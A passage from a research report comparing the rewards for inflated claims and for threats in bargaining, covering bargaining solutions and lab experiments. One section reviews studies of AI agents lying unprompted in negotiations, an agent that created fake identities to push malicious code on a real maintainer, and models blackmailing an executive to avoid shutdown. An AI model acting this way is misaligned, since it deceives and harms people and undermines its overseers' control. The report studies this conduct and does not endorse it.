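People can also overstate what they are owed without lying. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) showed this in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*. They gave pairs of students the file of a real lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. One student in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Before negotiating, each student privately guessed what a judge had awarded and received a bonus for a close guess, so nobody had a reason to exaggerate.

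Some students learned their role before they read the file. In these pairs, the motorcyclist's guess was on average 18,555 dollars higher than the driver's, although both had read the same pages. This gap was more than half of the 30,560 dollars the judge actually awarded. When students learned their role only after reading, the gap was only 6,936 dollars. Negotiations failed in 28 percent of the pairs in the first group and 6 percent in the second. The timing matters because people who already know their side appear to read the evidence in its favour, and can't easily undo this later.

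Penalties do little to deter sincere but mistaken claims, because the person making them doesn't expect to pay. Suppose Ann sincerely remembers lending 50, when the true amount was 40. Proving a true unit costs 0.3, claiming a false one costs 0.6, and the court uses the contested garment rule. Ann claims the last 10 units because she expects them to bring her 5 and cost her 3, but they cost her 6. The penalty has made her worse off without deterring her, and Ben has lost 5.

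In *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims*, Simon Gächter and Arno Riedl (2005) studied bargaining between two people with good claims that can't both be met. A quiz determined which participant had earned the larger claim. The amount available then turned out to be too small for both claims, and the two had to agree on a division. The claims had no legal force, so a purely self-interested negotiator could have ignored them, but they affected the opening offers, the size of concessions, the length of the talks and whether the pair reached a deal.

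In a companion paper in 2006, Gächter and Riedl compared these agreements with what people who had no stake in the outcome thought was fair. The outsiders favoured proportional division, while the agreements came closest to constrained equal awards. For Ann and Ben, proportional division gives 33.3 and 66.7, and constrained equal awards gives 40 and 60. The participant with the smaller claim therefore got more by bargaining than outsiders thought fair, but still less than the other participant.

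The claims in these experiments were true, because everyone could see who had won the quiz. The results show that an accepted entitlement affects a settlement even when no rule requires it to. A false claim should also affect the settlement if it is accepted in the same way, but the other side will presumably resist a claim it doubts.

### False statements by AI agents

Language models, the text-generating AI systems behind most current software agents, make false claims in negotiations even when nobody asks them to. *The Point of No Return* (2026) put models in situations where deception would help them, but never prompted them to deceive. In one, a candidate negotiating an offer can falsely claim to have a better one elsewhere. The experimenters collected equal numbers of honest and deceptive runs so that they could estimate, sentence by sentence, how likely a model's written reasoning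 was to end in a lie. The data therefore show that models invent outside offers unprompted, but not how often they do it.

*Evolving Deception* (2026) compared bidding agents whose instructions allowed deception with others whose instructions didn't mention it. The agents deceived even when their instructions didn't mention it, with a deception rate above 84 percent. Permission made them deceive more but did not help them win. On a measure of how densely a bid was packed with deception, OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 0.64 to 0.78. In bidding over several rounds, one group of strong models won 80 percent of the time when the instructions didn't mention deception and 66 percent when they allowed it.

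Misleading claims and omissions may be a bigger problem than outright lies. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) had five models bargain against copies of themselves, and in some versions one side had information that the other lacked. The study scored the informed side's honesty from 0, for an outright lie, to 4, with 2 as neutral, and all five models scored well below 2. They seldom lied outright, but they regularly made misleading claims or withheld facts that would have helped the other side. An auditor who checked each sentence against the records might therefore find few problems.

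Rates of deception differ widely between models. *Four Bridges* (2026) tested models in a game where one agent knows about a deadly room and three others don't. The informed agent behaved deceptively in 6 percent of runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, and in every run with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.6. The game involves no division of money, so these figures don't measure claim inflation. They do suggest that a single average for AI agents would mean little, because the amount of inflation on a platform would depend on which models its users chose.

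Other experiments instruct an agent to deceive, so they measure how well and how willingly it follows that instruction. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), one agent tries to get another to approve something. In the deception part, 77 percent of the transcripts contained a false claim, with a range of 29 to 99 percent across models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and xAI's Grok 4.20 made false claims almost every time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in 69 percent of its transcripts and made a false claim in 39 percent. Agents lied about their own capabilities in 10 percent of the transcripts.

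These counts leave out statements that nobody could check, so they understate how much the agents made up. This matters for claims about need or contribution, because an agent that invents a hardship for its client might still be counted as perfectly honest.

Whether agents lie unprompted also matters for policy. If agents lie only when their operators tell them to, a platform can treat the operator as the liar and fine them, but if agents lie unasked, an honest operator can end up with an inflated claim without knowing it. Ann might tell her agent only to "get the best settlement you can", and the agent might then describe her loan of 40 as 60. A fine would still give her a reason to choose a more honest model or check what it says, but being honest herself would no longer guarantee that she avoids the fine.

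### What the lies earn

AI agents seem to gain from lying, but not very much. *PieArena* (2026) analysed 3,270 runs of negotiations over several issues. An agent that told one more lie per message than its opponent took 3.23 percentage points more of the joint gain. A gap that large is unusual, and for the typical gap of about 0.6 lies per message, the advantage was 1.86 points.

The analysis controls for the scenario and the models playing, but the link may still not be causal, because an agent that bargains hard may both lie more and concede less. The analysis also covers only talks that ended in a deal that benefited both sides. It therefore leaves out any lies that drove the other side away, so the true return on lying could be lower than estimated. *PieArena* also found that the side with the better reputation took a smaller share, perhaps because generous agents earn a good reputation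 by giving more away.

In *Inter-Agent Influence*, the second agent approved the request in 27 percent of transcripts in which the first agent made no false claim. When the first agent did make a false claim, the second approved the request in 40 percent of transcripts if the first did not later admit the deception, and in 44 percent if it did. The false claims may not explain all of this difference, because transcripts in which the first agent refused to deceive contain no false claim and probably little other persuasion either.

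A lie helps the liar only if the other side believes it. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, the uninformed agents generally scored at or above the midpoint on a credulity scale of 0 to 4, and they made price concessions. When neither side had an information advantage, the models from OpenAI and Anthropic became slightly sceptical, scoring between 1.44 and 1.81. So these models were more trusting when the other side knew more than they did.

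Scepticism alone would not solve this, because an agent that doubts every claim also rejects true ones. In *Four Bridges*, at least one uninformed agent entered the deadly room in 94 percent of runs, and honest warnings did not generally lower that rate. Honest creditors also lose out when other agents discount every claim.

More capable models may widen the gap between strong and weak parties. Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models and up to ten agents at a time (*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, ICML 2026). The agents divided items, negotiated treaties or chose how to spend a shared budget. Stronger models increased the total gain and also took more from weaker opponents. Differences in ability mattered least in treaty bargaining, and giving a model more time to reason did not reliably improve its results.

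An agent can take a larger share without lying, for example by noticing that its opponent is in a hurry, so the study doesn't show that stronger models inflate their claims more. But it gives some reason to doubt that inflated claims will cancel out if everyone uses an AI agent. If Ben's agent is better at making a padded claim sound plausible, he gains at Ann's expense even if both agents exaggerate.

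### Invented people

The clearest case of AI agents using false identities comes from a test that went wrong. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported on 122 runs of its cybersecurity challenges. In 10 of them, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was running without the filters that normally block misuse.

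In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It created fake online identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who spotted the malicious code and refused. The agent had been told to solve the challenge, but nobody had told it to invent supporters. According to the technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people.

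The agent used the same method as a false claimant, though it was not claiming a share of anything. A platform that counts voices or claimants could face this even if no user planned it. The rate is hard to generalise because the agents were working on hacking tasks, which involve deception, and almost all the incidents involved one model.

### Threats by AI agents

Much of the evidence on threats comes from a different kind of experiment. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) had 16 models work as an email assistant in a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon and was having an affair. Nobody instructed the model to use this information. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in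 79 percent. Explicit instructions against such behaviour made it less common but did not stop it.

This kind of blackmail is a threat in the strict sense, because exposing the affair would not help the model after the shutdown. But the experimenters designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to protect itself. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of the runs where it wrote that it thought the scenario was real, compared with 6.5 percent of those where it wrote that it was probably being tested. The models tested date from the first half of 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

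The 96 percent figure for threats and the 84 percent figure for deceptive bids don't show that models threaten more readily than they lie. Both settings encouraged the behaviour they measured, and the stakes differed, since the bidding agents stood to lose a bid while the email assistant faced being switched off. A fair comparison would let the same models lie or threaten in the same negotiation, with the same amount at stake.

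Even then, some statements would be hard to classify. If Ann's agent says it will walk away unless it gets 60, it may be reporting a better offer from somebody else, which is only a warning. It may have invented that offer, which is a lie about the facts. Or it may have no other offer and be claiming that it will leave anyway, at a loss to Ann, which is a threat. Only someone who knows Ann's real alternatives, as an experimenter would, can tell which it is.

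## How do bargaining solutions reward threats, and do claims reduce the reward?

The reward for an inflated claim depends on the division rule. Similarly, the reward for a threat depends on how the parties share the gains from a deal, which varies between bargaining solutions.

### Choosing what happens if talks fail

In 1950, Nash took the disagreement payoffs as given. In his 1953 paper, he let the parties choose them. Each party first commits to what it will do if there is no deal, and these commitments together determine the disagreement payoffs $d_A$ and $d_B$. If Ann and Ben are dividing money and care only about the amount, each then receives their own disagreement payoff plus half of what is left:

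$$x_A = d_A + \frac{E - d_A - d_B}{2} = \frac{E + d_A - d_B}{2}$$

Only the difference between the disagreement payoffs matters, so Ann commits to whatever makes $d_A - d_B$ as large as possible, and Ben commits to whatever makes it as small as possible.

Ann's threat of a spiteful lawsuit, which would cost her 10 and Ben 30, raised her award from 50 to 60. Suppose Ben can threaten to countersue, which would cost him 5 and Ann 15. Ann's disagreement payoff is 20 higher than Ben's if only she threatens, 10 lower if only he does, and 10 higher if both do. Each does better by threatening, whatever the other does, so both threaten, and they settle out of court at 55 for Ann and 45 for Ben.

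A threat generally raises a party's award by half of the harm to the other side, minus half of the harm to itself. In a 2013 paper, Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai extended Nash's idea and called the result the cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value. The parties choose the actions that maximise their total payoff, then use side payments to adjust each party's share. The adjustment depends on how well each party would do in a fight where each side tries to maximise its own payoff minus the other's.

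In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor objects that the CoCo value encourages people to invent ever nastier ways to hurt each other. If Ann gains an option that costs her nothing to use and that Ben would pay 1,000 dollars to avoid, the CoCo value gives her 500 dollars more. This reward can exceed the amount being divided. If Ann and Ben are dividing 100 dollars and would otherwise get 50 each, Ann now receives 550, so Ben has to pay 450 of his own money.

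### When preparing a threat is expensive

A threat can be wasteful even if nobody carries it out, because armies and lawyers cost money even if they are never used. In *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002) asked which bargaining solution leads to the least of this waste.

In their model, two parties claim the same piece of land. Each divides its labour between making weapons and farming. They can fight for the land or divide it peacefully. If they fight, the winner takes all of it, and having more weapons improves a party's chance of winning. Both prefer to divide it because each extra acre adds less to a farm's output than the one before. By the time they negotiate, they have already spent the labour on weapons.

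Let $d_A$ be the output Ann can expect if they fight, and let $b_A$ be her best feasible payoff, which is what she would get if Ben received only enough to keep him from fighting. Anbarci and colleagues compare three solutions:

- Splitting the surplus gives both parties the same gain over fighting, so $x_A - d_A = x_B - d_B$.
- Equal sacrifice makes both fall short of their best payoffs by the same amount, so $b_A - x_A = b_B - x_B$.
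- The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves both parties the same fraction of the way from their fighting payoff to their best payoff.

If the two parties are identical, each gets half of the land under all three solutions, so the weapons are wasted. Both parties are best off under equal sacrifice, second best under Kalai-Smorodinsky and worst off under splitting the surplus.

The reason is that an extra weapon would change the division by a different amount under each rule. When the parties split the surplus, a weapon directly raises the payoff from which Ann's gain is measured, and Ben shares the loss because the surplus shrinks. Under equal sacrifice, the weapon helps Ann only by lowering Ben's best payoff. It also takes labour from her farm, which lowers her own best payoff and therefore her award.

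Diminishing returns weaken the incentive further. An extra weapon for Ann raises the least land she would accept, which lowers the most land Ben could hope for. At his best outcome, Ben has a lot of land and would hardly miss an acre. Ann's payoff from fighting is equivalent to having little land, so an extra acre is worth more to her. The weapon therefore changes the fighting payoffs more than the best payoffs.

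For example, suppose neither party has any other land, output is the square root of land times labour, and each party's chance of winning equals its share of all the weapons. The table shows the equilibrium.

| Solution | Labour spent on weapons | Output compared with no weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the surplus | 45% | 74% |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 35% | 81% |
| Equal sacrifice | 27% | 86% |

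If a rule always halved the land and both parties obeyed it, neither would have a reason to arm. But if Ben had no weapons, Ann would need only a few to take all the land, so she would not accept half.

Anbarci and colleagues think this explains why governments condemn threats while continuing to arm. A norm that gives threats less influence on settlements could reduce spending on arms, so condemning threats while arming isn't necessarily hypocritical. The same reasoning applies to litigation, with legal costs in place of spending on arms. The model assumes that both sides keep to the solution they expected when they armed. In practice, a side that had armed more heavily would want to switch to a solution that rewarded it for its arms.

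The ranking can fail when the parties are very different or the contested land matters little to them. A solution that wastes less may then give one party a smaller share, so no solution is best for both. In simulations, Anbarci and colleagues found that this happened only when the differences were substantial, and that neither of the other two solutions was ever best for both parties. They left out Nash's solution because it was hard to compare mathematically, but in simulations it resembled Kalai-Smorodinsky more than it did the other two.

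The result also depends on diminishing returns. If Ann and Ben divide money and value each unit equally, Ann's best payoff is $E - d_B$ and Ben's is $E - d_A$. All three solutions then give Ann $(E + d_A - d_B)/2$, as in Nash's theory, so choosing equal sacrifice does nothing to discourage threats.

An even more important limitation for claims-based division is that everyone knows the best payoffs in this model. They follow from the land, the weapons and the technology, so nobody has to report them and nobody can inflate them. Equal sacrifice has its roots in the work on claims by O'Neill and by Aumann and Maschler. If stated claims replace the best payoffs, it becomes constrained equal losses, and for two parties who each claim no more than the estate it gives Ann

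$$x_A = \frac{E + c_A - c_B}{2}$$

This formula is the same as the one for threats, except that claims replace disagreement payoffs. Ann no longer gains from weapons, but she gains half a unit for each unit she adds to her claim.

### Fallbacks that a party would really choose

Another approach keeps disagreement payoffs but ignores threats that a party would not want to carry out. Diffractor traces the CoCo value's weakness to the axiom that having more options never reduces a party's payoff. If Ann had to sue when talks failed, Ben would pay to avoid the lawsuit. The axiom then requires that she get at least as much when she is free not to sue.

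Diffractor rejects this step, because someone might pay to avoid an otherwise unavoidable harm but not pay a person who could choose not to cause it. The game of Chicken shows why the axiom can fail. Two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. If one car has no steering wheel, the other driver has to swerve. Once that car has a steering wheel, the other driver can demand that they each swerve some of the time.

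Diffractor therefore suggests that the fallback be an equilibrium, meaning that each party's planned action is its best response to the other's. In the lawsuit example, suing would cost Ann 10 and countersuing would cost Ben 5, so neither threat affects the fallback. Each has a fallback of 30, and they settle at 50 each. If a party would gain by suing, the lawsuit does affect the fallback, which matches Schelling's distinction between threats and warnings.

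Diffractor prefers correlated equilibria, in which the parties can coordinate their actions using a shared random signal, such as a coin toss. Compared with Nash equilibria, these are easier to compute, and a random choice between two of them is also a correlated equilibrium.

But there may be several equilibria. Suppose that if talks fail, Ann and Ben can each occupy the trader's shop. If only one does, that party gets 50 and the other gets 10. If both do, they fight and get nothing, and if neither does, they get 25 each. In one equilibrium only Ann occupies the shop, and in another only Ben does. Ann's award is 70 if the first is the fallback and 30 if the second is. Choosing between them with a fair coin gives her 50, but a biased coin could give her anything from 30 to 70. With three or more parties, it is also unclear what a coalition could expect if talks failed, because that depends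 on whether the others cooperate.

One commenter on the post objected that an agent can choose a whole policy in advance, so driving straight ahead in Chicken is a real option, and perhaps the best one if talks have already failed. The commenter suggested that the fallback should be whatever really happens when bargaining fails, but noted that nobody observes the conflicts that agreements prevent. Agents would also have a reason to change their preferences before bargaining, to get a better fallback equilibrium. The commenter thought this a weak objection, because the CoCo value probably doesn't reward honest reporting either.

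### The ROSE value

Diffractor later proposed the ROSE value, which stands for "random-order surplus extraction". Imagine that Ann moves first. She chooses an action, and then pays Ben just enough to respond in the way that maximises their total payoff instead of his own. For each of her actions, what she can extract is the highest total that Ben's response could produce, minus the most he could get for himself. Let $s_A$ be the largest amount she can extract this way, $s_B$ the corresponding amount when Ben moves first, and $M$ the highest possible total. Ann receives

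$$x_A = \frac{M + s_A - s_B}{2}$$

Suppose Ben alone decides what to do with a field. If he keeps it, he earns 60 and Ann earns nothing. If he lets Ann use it, she earns 90 and he earns 10. The total is highest when Ann uses the field, so $M$ is 100. Ann can extract 40, because Ben could earn 60 without her. If Ben moves first, he can extract 60 by keeping the field. The ROSE value is therefore 40 for Ann and 60 for Ben, so he lets her use the field and she pays him 50.

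Now suppose Ben can also flood Ann's house, which would make her lose 100 and leave him with 55. The table shows how this option affects the payoffs (Ann/Ben).

| Solution | Without the flood option | With it |
|---|---|---|
| CoCo value | 20 / 80 | -27.5 / 127.5 |
| Equilibrium fallback, surplus split equally | 20 / 80 | 20 / 80 |
| ROSE value | 40 / 60 | 40 / 60 |

With an equilibrium as the fallback, Ben's threat to flood the house gains him nothing, because he would rather keep the field. But a small change in his preferences can alter this. If flooding the house left him with 60.1 instead of 55, flooding would become his best option, and Ann's payoff would fall from 20 to about -30. Under the ROSE value, her payoff would fall only from 40 to 39.9.

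When only Ben can act and Ann can only pay, Diffractor shows that the ROSE value is the only solution with five properties. Each party gets at least what it can secure alone, the total is as large as possible, and duplicate options make no difference. Ben never loses by having more options, and costless ways of destroying payoffs do not change the result. In the example of the field, the proof works as follows:

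1. Suppose Ben can only let Ann use the field or press a button that gives Ann 40 and himself 60. Ann is sure of at least 40, and Ben can secure 60. Since the total cannot exceed 100, they must get exactly 40 and 60.
2. Let Ben also destroy any part of either payoff at no cost. By assumption, this changes nothing.
3. Give him back the options of keeping the field and flooding the house. He could already have produced the same payoffs by pressing the button and destroying part of the result, so this changes nothing either.
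4. Remove the button and the power to destroy payoffs. Ben now has fewer options, so he can't get more than 60, but he can still secure 60 by keeping the field. Ann gets the other 40.

The ROSE value also resists costless destruction when both parties can act. If Ann could destroy 1,000 of Ben's payoff whatever he did, using this power would lower the total and Ben's best alternative by the same amount, so she could extract no more than before.

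Diffractor admits that conditional threats still work. Suppose Ann has a device that destroys 100 of Ben's payoff unless he lets her use the field. His best alternative falls from 60 to 10, so she can extract 90, and her ROSE value rises from 40 to 65. A device that destroyed 1,000 would not raise it above 65. The reward for a threat depends on what Ann gets if Ben gives in, and threatening greater harm eventually stops increasing that reward.

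When both parties can act, Diffractor's proof that the ROSE value is the only suitable solution needs axioms that are less obviously reasonable. A first extension to more than two parties could give someone less than they could secure alone, so Diffractor replaced it with an average over all the orders in which the parties could move. If the parties cannot pay each other, there may be several ROSE outcomes, and they must then bargain over which to choose. Diffractor has not proved that such an outcome always exists, and asks whether the values can be computed efficiently for many parties.

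### The baker who has already baked

One reader gave an example of what the ROSE value can leave out. A baker has made some bread and can either give it to a customer or throw it away. He gets nothing from either choice, so a payment of one cent is enough to make him prefer giving it to the customer. The reader asked how an honest baker could make a profit that way.

If the baker had phoned before baking and said the ingredients would cost $1, a customer who wanted the bread would have committed to paying $1.01. If the customer had only an even chance of wanting bread, the price could be $2.02, payable only if they did. Either way, the baker would just cover his costs, and almost all the benefit would go to the customer. Diffractor proves that no party's ROSE value exceeds the most it could earn without side payments, but is not sure how to interpret this.

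The price also depends on how one describes the situation. In Diffractor's version for bargaining problems, both parties must agree on an outcome, and a widget worth 5 to the seller and 13 to the buyer sells for 9. By the same reasoning, the baker would get half of what the bread is worth to the customer, but what he spent on ingredients would still not affect the price.

A rule based on entitlements could account for the cost of the ingredients. The customer would then need a way to check that cost, because a baker who spent 1 dollar could claim to have spent 3.

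### How claims limit the reward for threats

Chun and Thomson's solution uses both claims and disagreement payoffs, since it takes the last feasible outcome on the line between the two points. When the parties divide money, it gives Ann

$$x_A = c_A - (C - E)\,\frac{c_A - d_A}{C - d_A - d_B}$$

The table shows how the threat of the spiteful lawsuit changes Ann's award if Ben honestly claims 80 and makes no threat himself.

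| Solution | No threat | Ann threatens to sue | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 50 | 60 | +10 |
| Chun and Thomson, Ann honestly claims 40 | 36.7 | 36 | -0.7 |
| Chun and Thomson, Ann claims 100 | 53.3 | 60 | +6.7 |

If Ann claims only what she is owed, the threat leaves her slightly worse off. Harming Ben raises her award a little, but lowering her own disagreement payoff reduces it by more. A threat that didn't lower her own payoff would still raise her award, but never above her claim. The option that harms Ben by 1,000 would bring her 550 under Nash's solution, but 39.8 under Chun and Thomson's if she claims the 40 she is owed.

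An inflated claim weakens this protection. If Ann claims 100, the same option raises her award to 95. Claims are therefore an effective limit on the reward for threats only if something else keeps them close to the entitlements.

### How people respond in the laboratory

Disagreement payoffs affect bargaining outcomes less in experiments than in theory. In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2013), participants bargained with changing opponents over a known amount, and both sides knew the disagreement payoffs, which were random and unequal. Participants responded about half as much as theory predicted to changes in either side's disagreement payoff. If theory predicts that a party gains half a unit for each unit its opponent's disagreement payoff falls, the party would actually gain about a quarter of a unit.

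Anbarci and Feltovich found the same weak response whether the parties bargained freely or made simultaneous demands, and in both early and late rounds. Moderate changes in the stakes had little effect. Standard models could not explain the result, even with risk aversion, but a simple model in which people also care about others' payoffs could. However, the disagreement payoffs were drawn at random, and people might respond differently to an opponent who has deliberately threatened them.

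*Bargaining Under the Threat of a Nuclear Option* (Heinicke, Mill and Orzen, 2024) tested an option that harms both sides. The 742 online participants bargained in pairs, with 60 seconds to divide 100 tokens by exchanging offers. They played 11 rounds with different disagreement payoffs, and an exact 50/50 split was not allowed. In one version, if talks failed, one party could reduce the other's payoff to nothing and its own to 9 tokens. In a second version, that party first had to activate the option and could do so visibly during the talks. A party that cared only about its own payoff would never use the option, because its ordinary disagreement payoff was always at least 30 tokens.

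Only 15 percent of holders ever used the option. They were more likely to use it when their own disagreement payoff was low and the other side's was high. Participants generally expected holders to use it more often than they did.

The option reduced joint payoffs by about 3 percent in the first version and 3.7 percent in the second. In the first, the party without the option lost 2.5 tokens on average, while the holder's average payoff did not change significantly. Holders got better deals when talks succeeded, but they lost tokens when they used the option. The option also led to more deals when the disagreement payoffs totalled more than 100, even though the parties would then have been better off jointly without one. In these cases, the share of talks that ended in a deal rose by 10 percentage points in the first version and 24 in the second.

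Activating the option did seem to get better offers from stubborn opponents. Holders tended to activate it after receiving low offers, which then rose by about 8 tokens on average. Some of this rise might have happened anyway, because offers usually improve as time runs out.

The holder had the most to gain when its disagreement payoff was 30 and the other party's was 60. In Nash's theory, a binding threat to use the option would raise the holder's award from 35 to 54.5. In the experiment, the holder's average payoff, including failed talks, rose by only 1.8 tokens in the first version and 6.7 in the second. Heinicke and colleagues gave holders no way to commit to using the option. Participants were also anonymous, and the other side did not learn until the end of the experiment whether a holder had used it, so holders could not build a reputation for carrying out threats. A program that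 the other side can inspect might let holders commit, which could bring the reward closer to Nash's prediction.

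## Is rewarding inflated claims a smaller problem than rewarding threats?

None of the works discussed here directly compares the reward for an inflated claim with the reward for a threat. The comparison below is original to this report and is derived from their formulas.

### A false 60 and a threatened 60

Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing 100 and neither may claim more than that. If their claims use up the estate, the contested garment rule gives Ann the first amount below. Nash's solution gives her the second, which has disagreement payoffs in place of claims:

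$$\frac{E + c_A - c_B}{2} \qquad\qquad \frac{E + d_A - d_B}{2}$$

Under the contested garment rule, Ann gets 30 if she honestly claims 40 and Ben claims 80. If she falsely claims another 60, she gets 60, taking 30 from Ben. Under Nash's solution, Ann gets 50 if she and Ben would each have 30 without a deal. If she can threaten to harm Ben by 60 without harming herself, she gets 80, also taking 30 from Ben.

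Ann gains nothing by claiming more than 100, because the rule ignores the excess. What she can gain from a threat is limited only by what Ben has to lose and is able to pay. If she can harm him by 300, then under Nash's solution she gets the whole estate of 100 and Ben pays her another 100 of his own money, which leaves her with 150 more than she would get without the threat.

Threats are possible even when there is no estate to divide. In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice has a button that would cost her $500 to press and would destroy all of Bob's money, and she demands $1,000 for not pressing it. By Nash's formula, she could have demanded $4,750.

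The two tactics also differ in when Ann has to pay for them. Supporting a false claim costs her money whether or not it works, but a threat costs her nothing if Ben gives in. Let $f$ be the false part of her claim and $p$ its cost per unit. Let $h$ be the harm that a threat would do to Ben, and $k$ what it would cost Ann to carry it out. Her net gains from the two tactics are

$$\frac{f}{2} - pf \qquad\qquad \frac{h - k}{2}$$

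If $p$ is 0.6, a false claim of 60 brings Ann 30 and costs her 36, so she is better off telling the truth. A threat to harm Ben by 60 at a cost to herself of 36 still gains her 12. A cost of half a unit per unit is enough to deter the false claim, but the threat pays until carrying it out would hurt Ann as much as Ben. (If she has to buy weapons or hire lawyers before she can make the threat, she pays that part of the cost in any case, as she does with a false claim.)

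These results depend on the two rules. Under the proportional rule, the same false claim of 60 brings Ann 22.2. If a solution uses claims as well as disagreement payoffs, as Chun and Thomson's does, Ann's threat can never raise her award above her claim.

### Why threats can do more damage

Money that moves from Ben to Ann is not lost. The two of them lose money together when talks fail, and if that happens with probability $\pi$, their expected loss is

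$$\pi\,(E - d_A - d_B)$$

If Ann and Ben each have 30 to fall back on, failed talks waste 40 of the 100. An inflated claim may make failure more likely, but it doesn't change what they have afterwards, whereas a threat does if Ann carries it out. Her spiteful lawsuit would leave her with 20 and Ben with nothing, wasting 80. If Ben countersued, Ann would end up with 5 and Ben with a loss of 5, wasting all 100. Talks without threats would have to fail two and a half times as often to waste as much as talks that end in both lawsuits.

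Fear of the lawsuits may make Ann and Ben more willing to settle. In the experiment by Heinicke and colleagues, the option to destroy the other side's payoff led to more deals in some cases, but it still lowered the parties' joint payoffs by about 3 percent.

Bank records can also protect Ben from Ann's false 60, but not from her lawsuit, because she hasn't lied about it.

Rewarding threats gives people a reason to spend money on the means of doing harm, and Anbarci and colleagues note that in a total war the costs can far exceed any apparent benefit. Weapons also last, so Ann can use the same army against her next neighbour, while a forged invoice from the trader is of little use to her in any other dispute.

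Onlookers make some threats harder to resist than stubborn demands. Stuart Armstrong's *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* compares extorters, who threaten to hurt people who don't pay, with "brinksmen", who threaten to walk away from a deal that would benefit both sides. Suppose Ann demands 10 each from twenty shopkeepers and would have to spend 15 to burn down a shop. If one refuses and she burns his shop, she ends up 25 worse off than if he had paid, but she frightens the other nineteen into paying her 190. She may even want somebody to refuse, so that she can make an example of them.

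Walking away from deals doesn't help Ann in the same way. If she has twenty possible business partners and is known for ruining negotiations, they will make her fewer and worse offers. A firm principle of refusing unfair deals therefore works better against a brinksman than against an extorter.

Armstrong's argument depends on the number of parties on each side. A government that faces many potential hostage-takers has good reason to refuse them all, because paying one would encourage the rest. If there are only two parties, as with the superpowers in the Cold War, there are no others to influence, and the two tactics are essentially the same. One reader objected that a dominant buyer such as Walmart gains from a reputation for walking away from deals. Armstrong replied that this is closer to extortion, since losing its only customer ruins a small supplier.

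### Why false claims can cost more in total

Ann needs a way to harm Ben before she can threaten him, but anyone can overstate a debt. False claims could therefore move more money overall, even if each moves less. Suppose a platform settles 1,000 disputes over 100 each. If someone gains 10 from a false claim in every dispute, false claims move 10,000 in total. If one dispute in a hundred involves a threat that moves 150, threats move 1,500. Threats would have to occur in about 7 percent of disputes to move as much as false claims.

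Honest parties also pay for the measures against false claims. When proof cost 0.25 per unit, Ann and Ben spent 30 of their 100 on it although neither lied. Threats can cause similar losses for people who never carry them out. In the example based on Anbarci and colleagues' model, splitting the surplus led both sides to arm so heavily that they lost 26 percent of their output.

Zumer and colleagues' bounds show that deterring false claims becomes harder as the number of claimants grows. Each victim also loses less, and so has less reason to object. If one of a hundred creditors gains 20 from a false claim, the other ninety-nine lose about 0.2 each. If challenging the claim costs 1, none of them will do so alone, although the group would gain 19 overall if one did. They may not know they have lost anything, whereas a threat works only if its target hears about it.

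False claimants make this worse, because a new account may cost almost nothing and can be hard to trace to its owner.

Conflicting claims can also prevent agreement. In the experiment by Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, students failed to agree 22 percentage points more often when they knew their side before they read the file. If each failure wasted 40 of every 100, the additional failures would waste 8.8 of every 100 on average. This figure reflects biased judgment more than deliberate inflation, but it suggests that a dispute about who deserves what can be wasteful even if nobody makes a threat.

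### When a claim becomes a threat

So far, Ann's claim has been a statement that Ben can doubt. If she binds herself to refuse anything below 60, Ben must accept 40 or there will be no deal. This is a threat, because without the commitment she would rather take 40 than fall back on 30. It works even if Ben knows that the trader owed her only 40.

Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) models parties who try to commit themselves in this way without being sure they will succeed. Each announces a demand. If the demands are incompatible, each can back down at a loss. Each side learns the size of its own loss only after making its demand, and doesn't know the other's.

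Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing an estate worth 100. Each can demand 40 or 60, and each gets 30 if talks fail. The penalty for backing down is usually close to zero, but occasionally it is so large that a party cannot back down. If both demand 60, each can then hold out or accept 40, and they split the estate equally if both back down. In the symmetric equilibrium, each holds out half the time, so talks fail a quarter of the time and each gets 45 on average. Someone who demanded 40 while the other demanded 60 would get only 40, so both demand 60, even though this wastes an average of 10 of the 100.

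*Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) reports Crawford's general result that when backing down is unlikely to carry a high penalty, every equilibrium involves some chance of disagreement. If parties can usually back down, a bold demand seems safe, so both make one.

Ann's threat to refuse a deal is limited, because refusing only deprives Ben of what he would gain from the deal. If he has 30 to fall back on, he will turn down any demand above 70. If Ann can also harm him, she can demand more. She can demand nearly 100 if the lawsuit would leave him with nothing and only she can commit herself. Under Nash's solution, her share rises by half of any harm she can threaten without hurting herself. If she can make a final offer that Ben can't counter, it rises by the full amount of that harm.

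Bolton and Karagözoğlu (2016), in *On the influence of hard leverage in a soft leverage bargaining game*, tested how commitment and claims work together. Participants played two heads of department who had to divide a salary budget. In the past, the better performer had received 75 percent, but the budget was now too small to pay both what they used to get. A quiz determined the better performer. Either participant could therefore point to a plausible standard, the old 75–25 split or an equal one.

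In the first version, pairs had ten minutes to negotiate freely. In the second, the better performer could end the talks at any time with a final offer. In the third, the better performer made a final offer without any talks.

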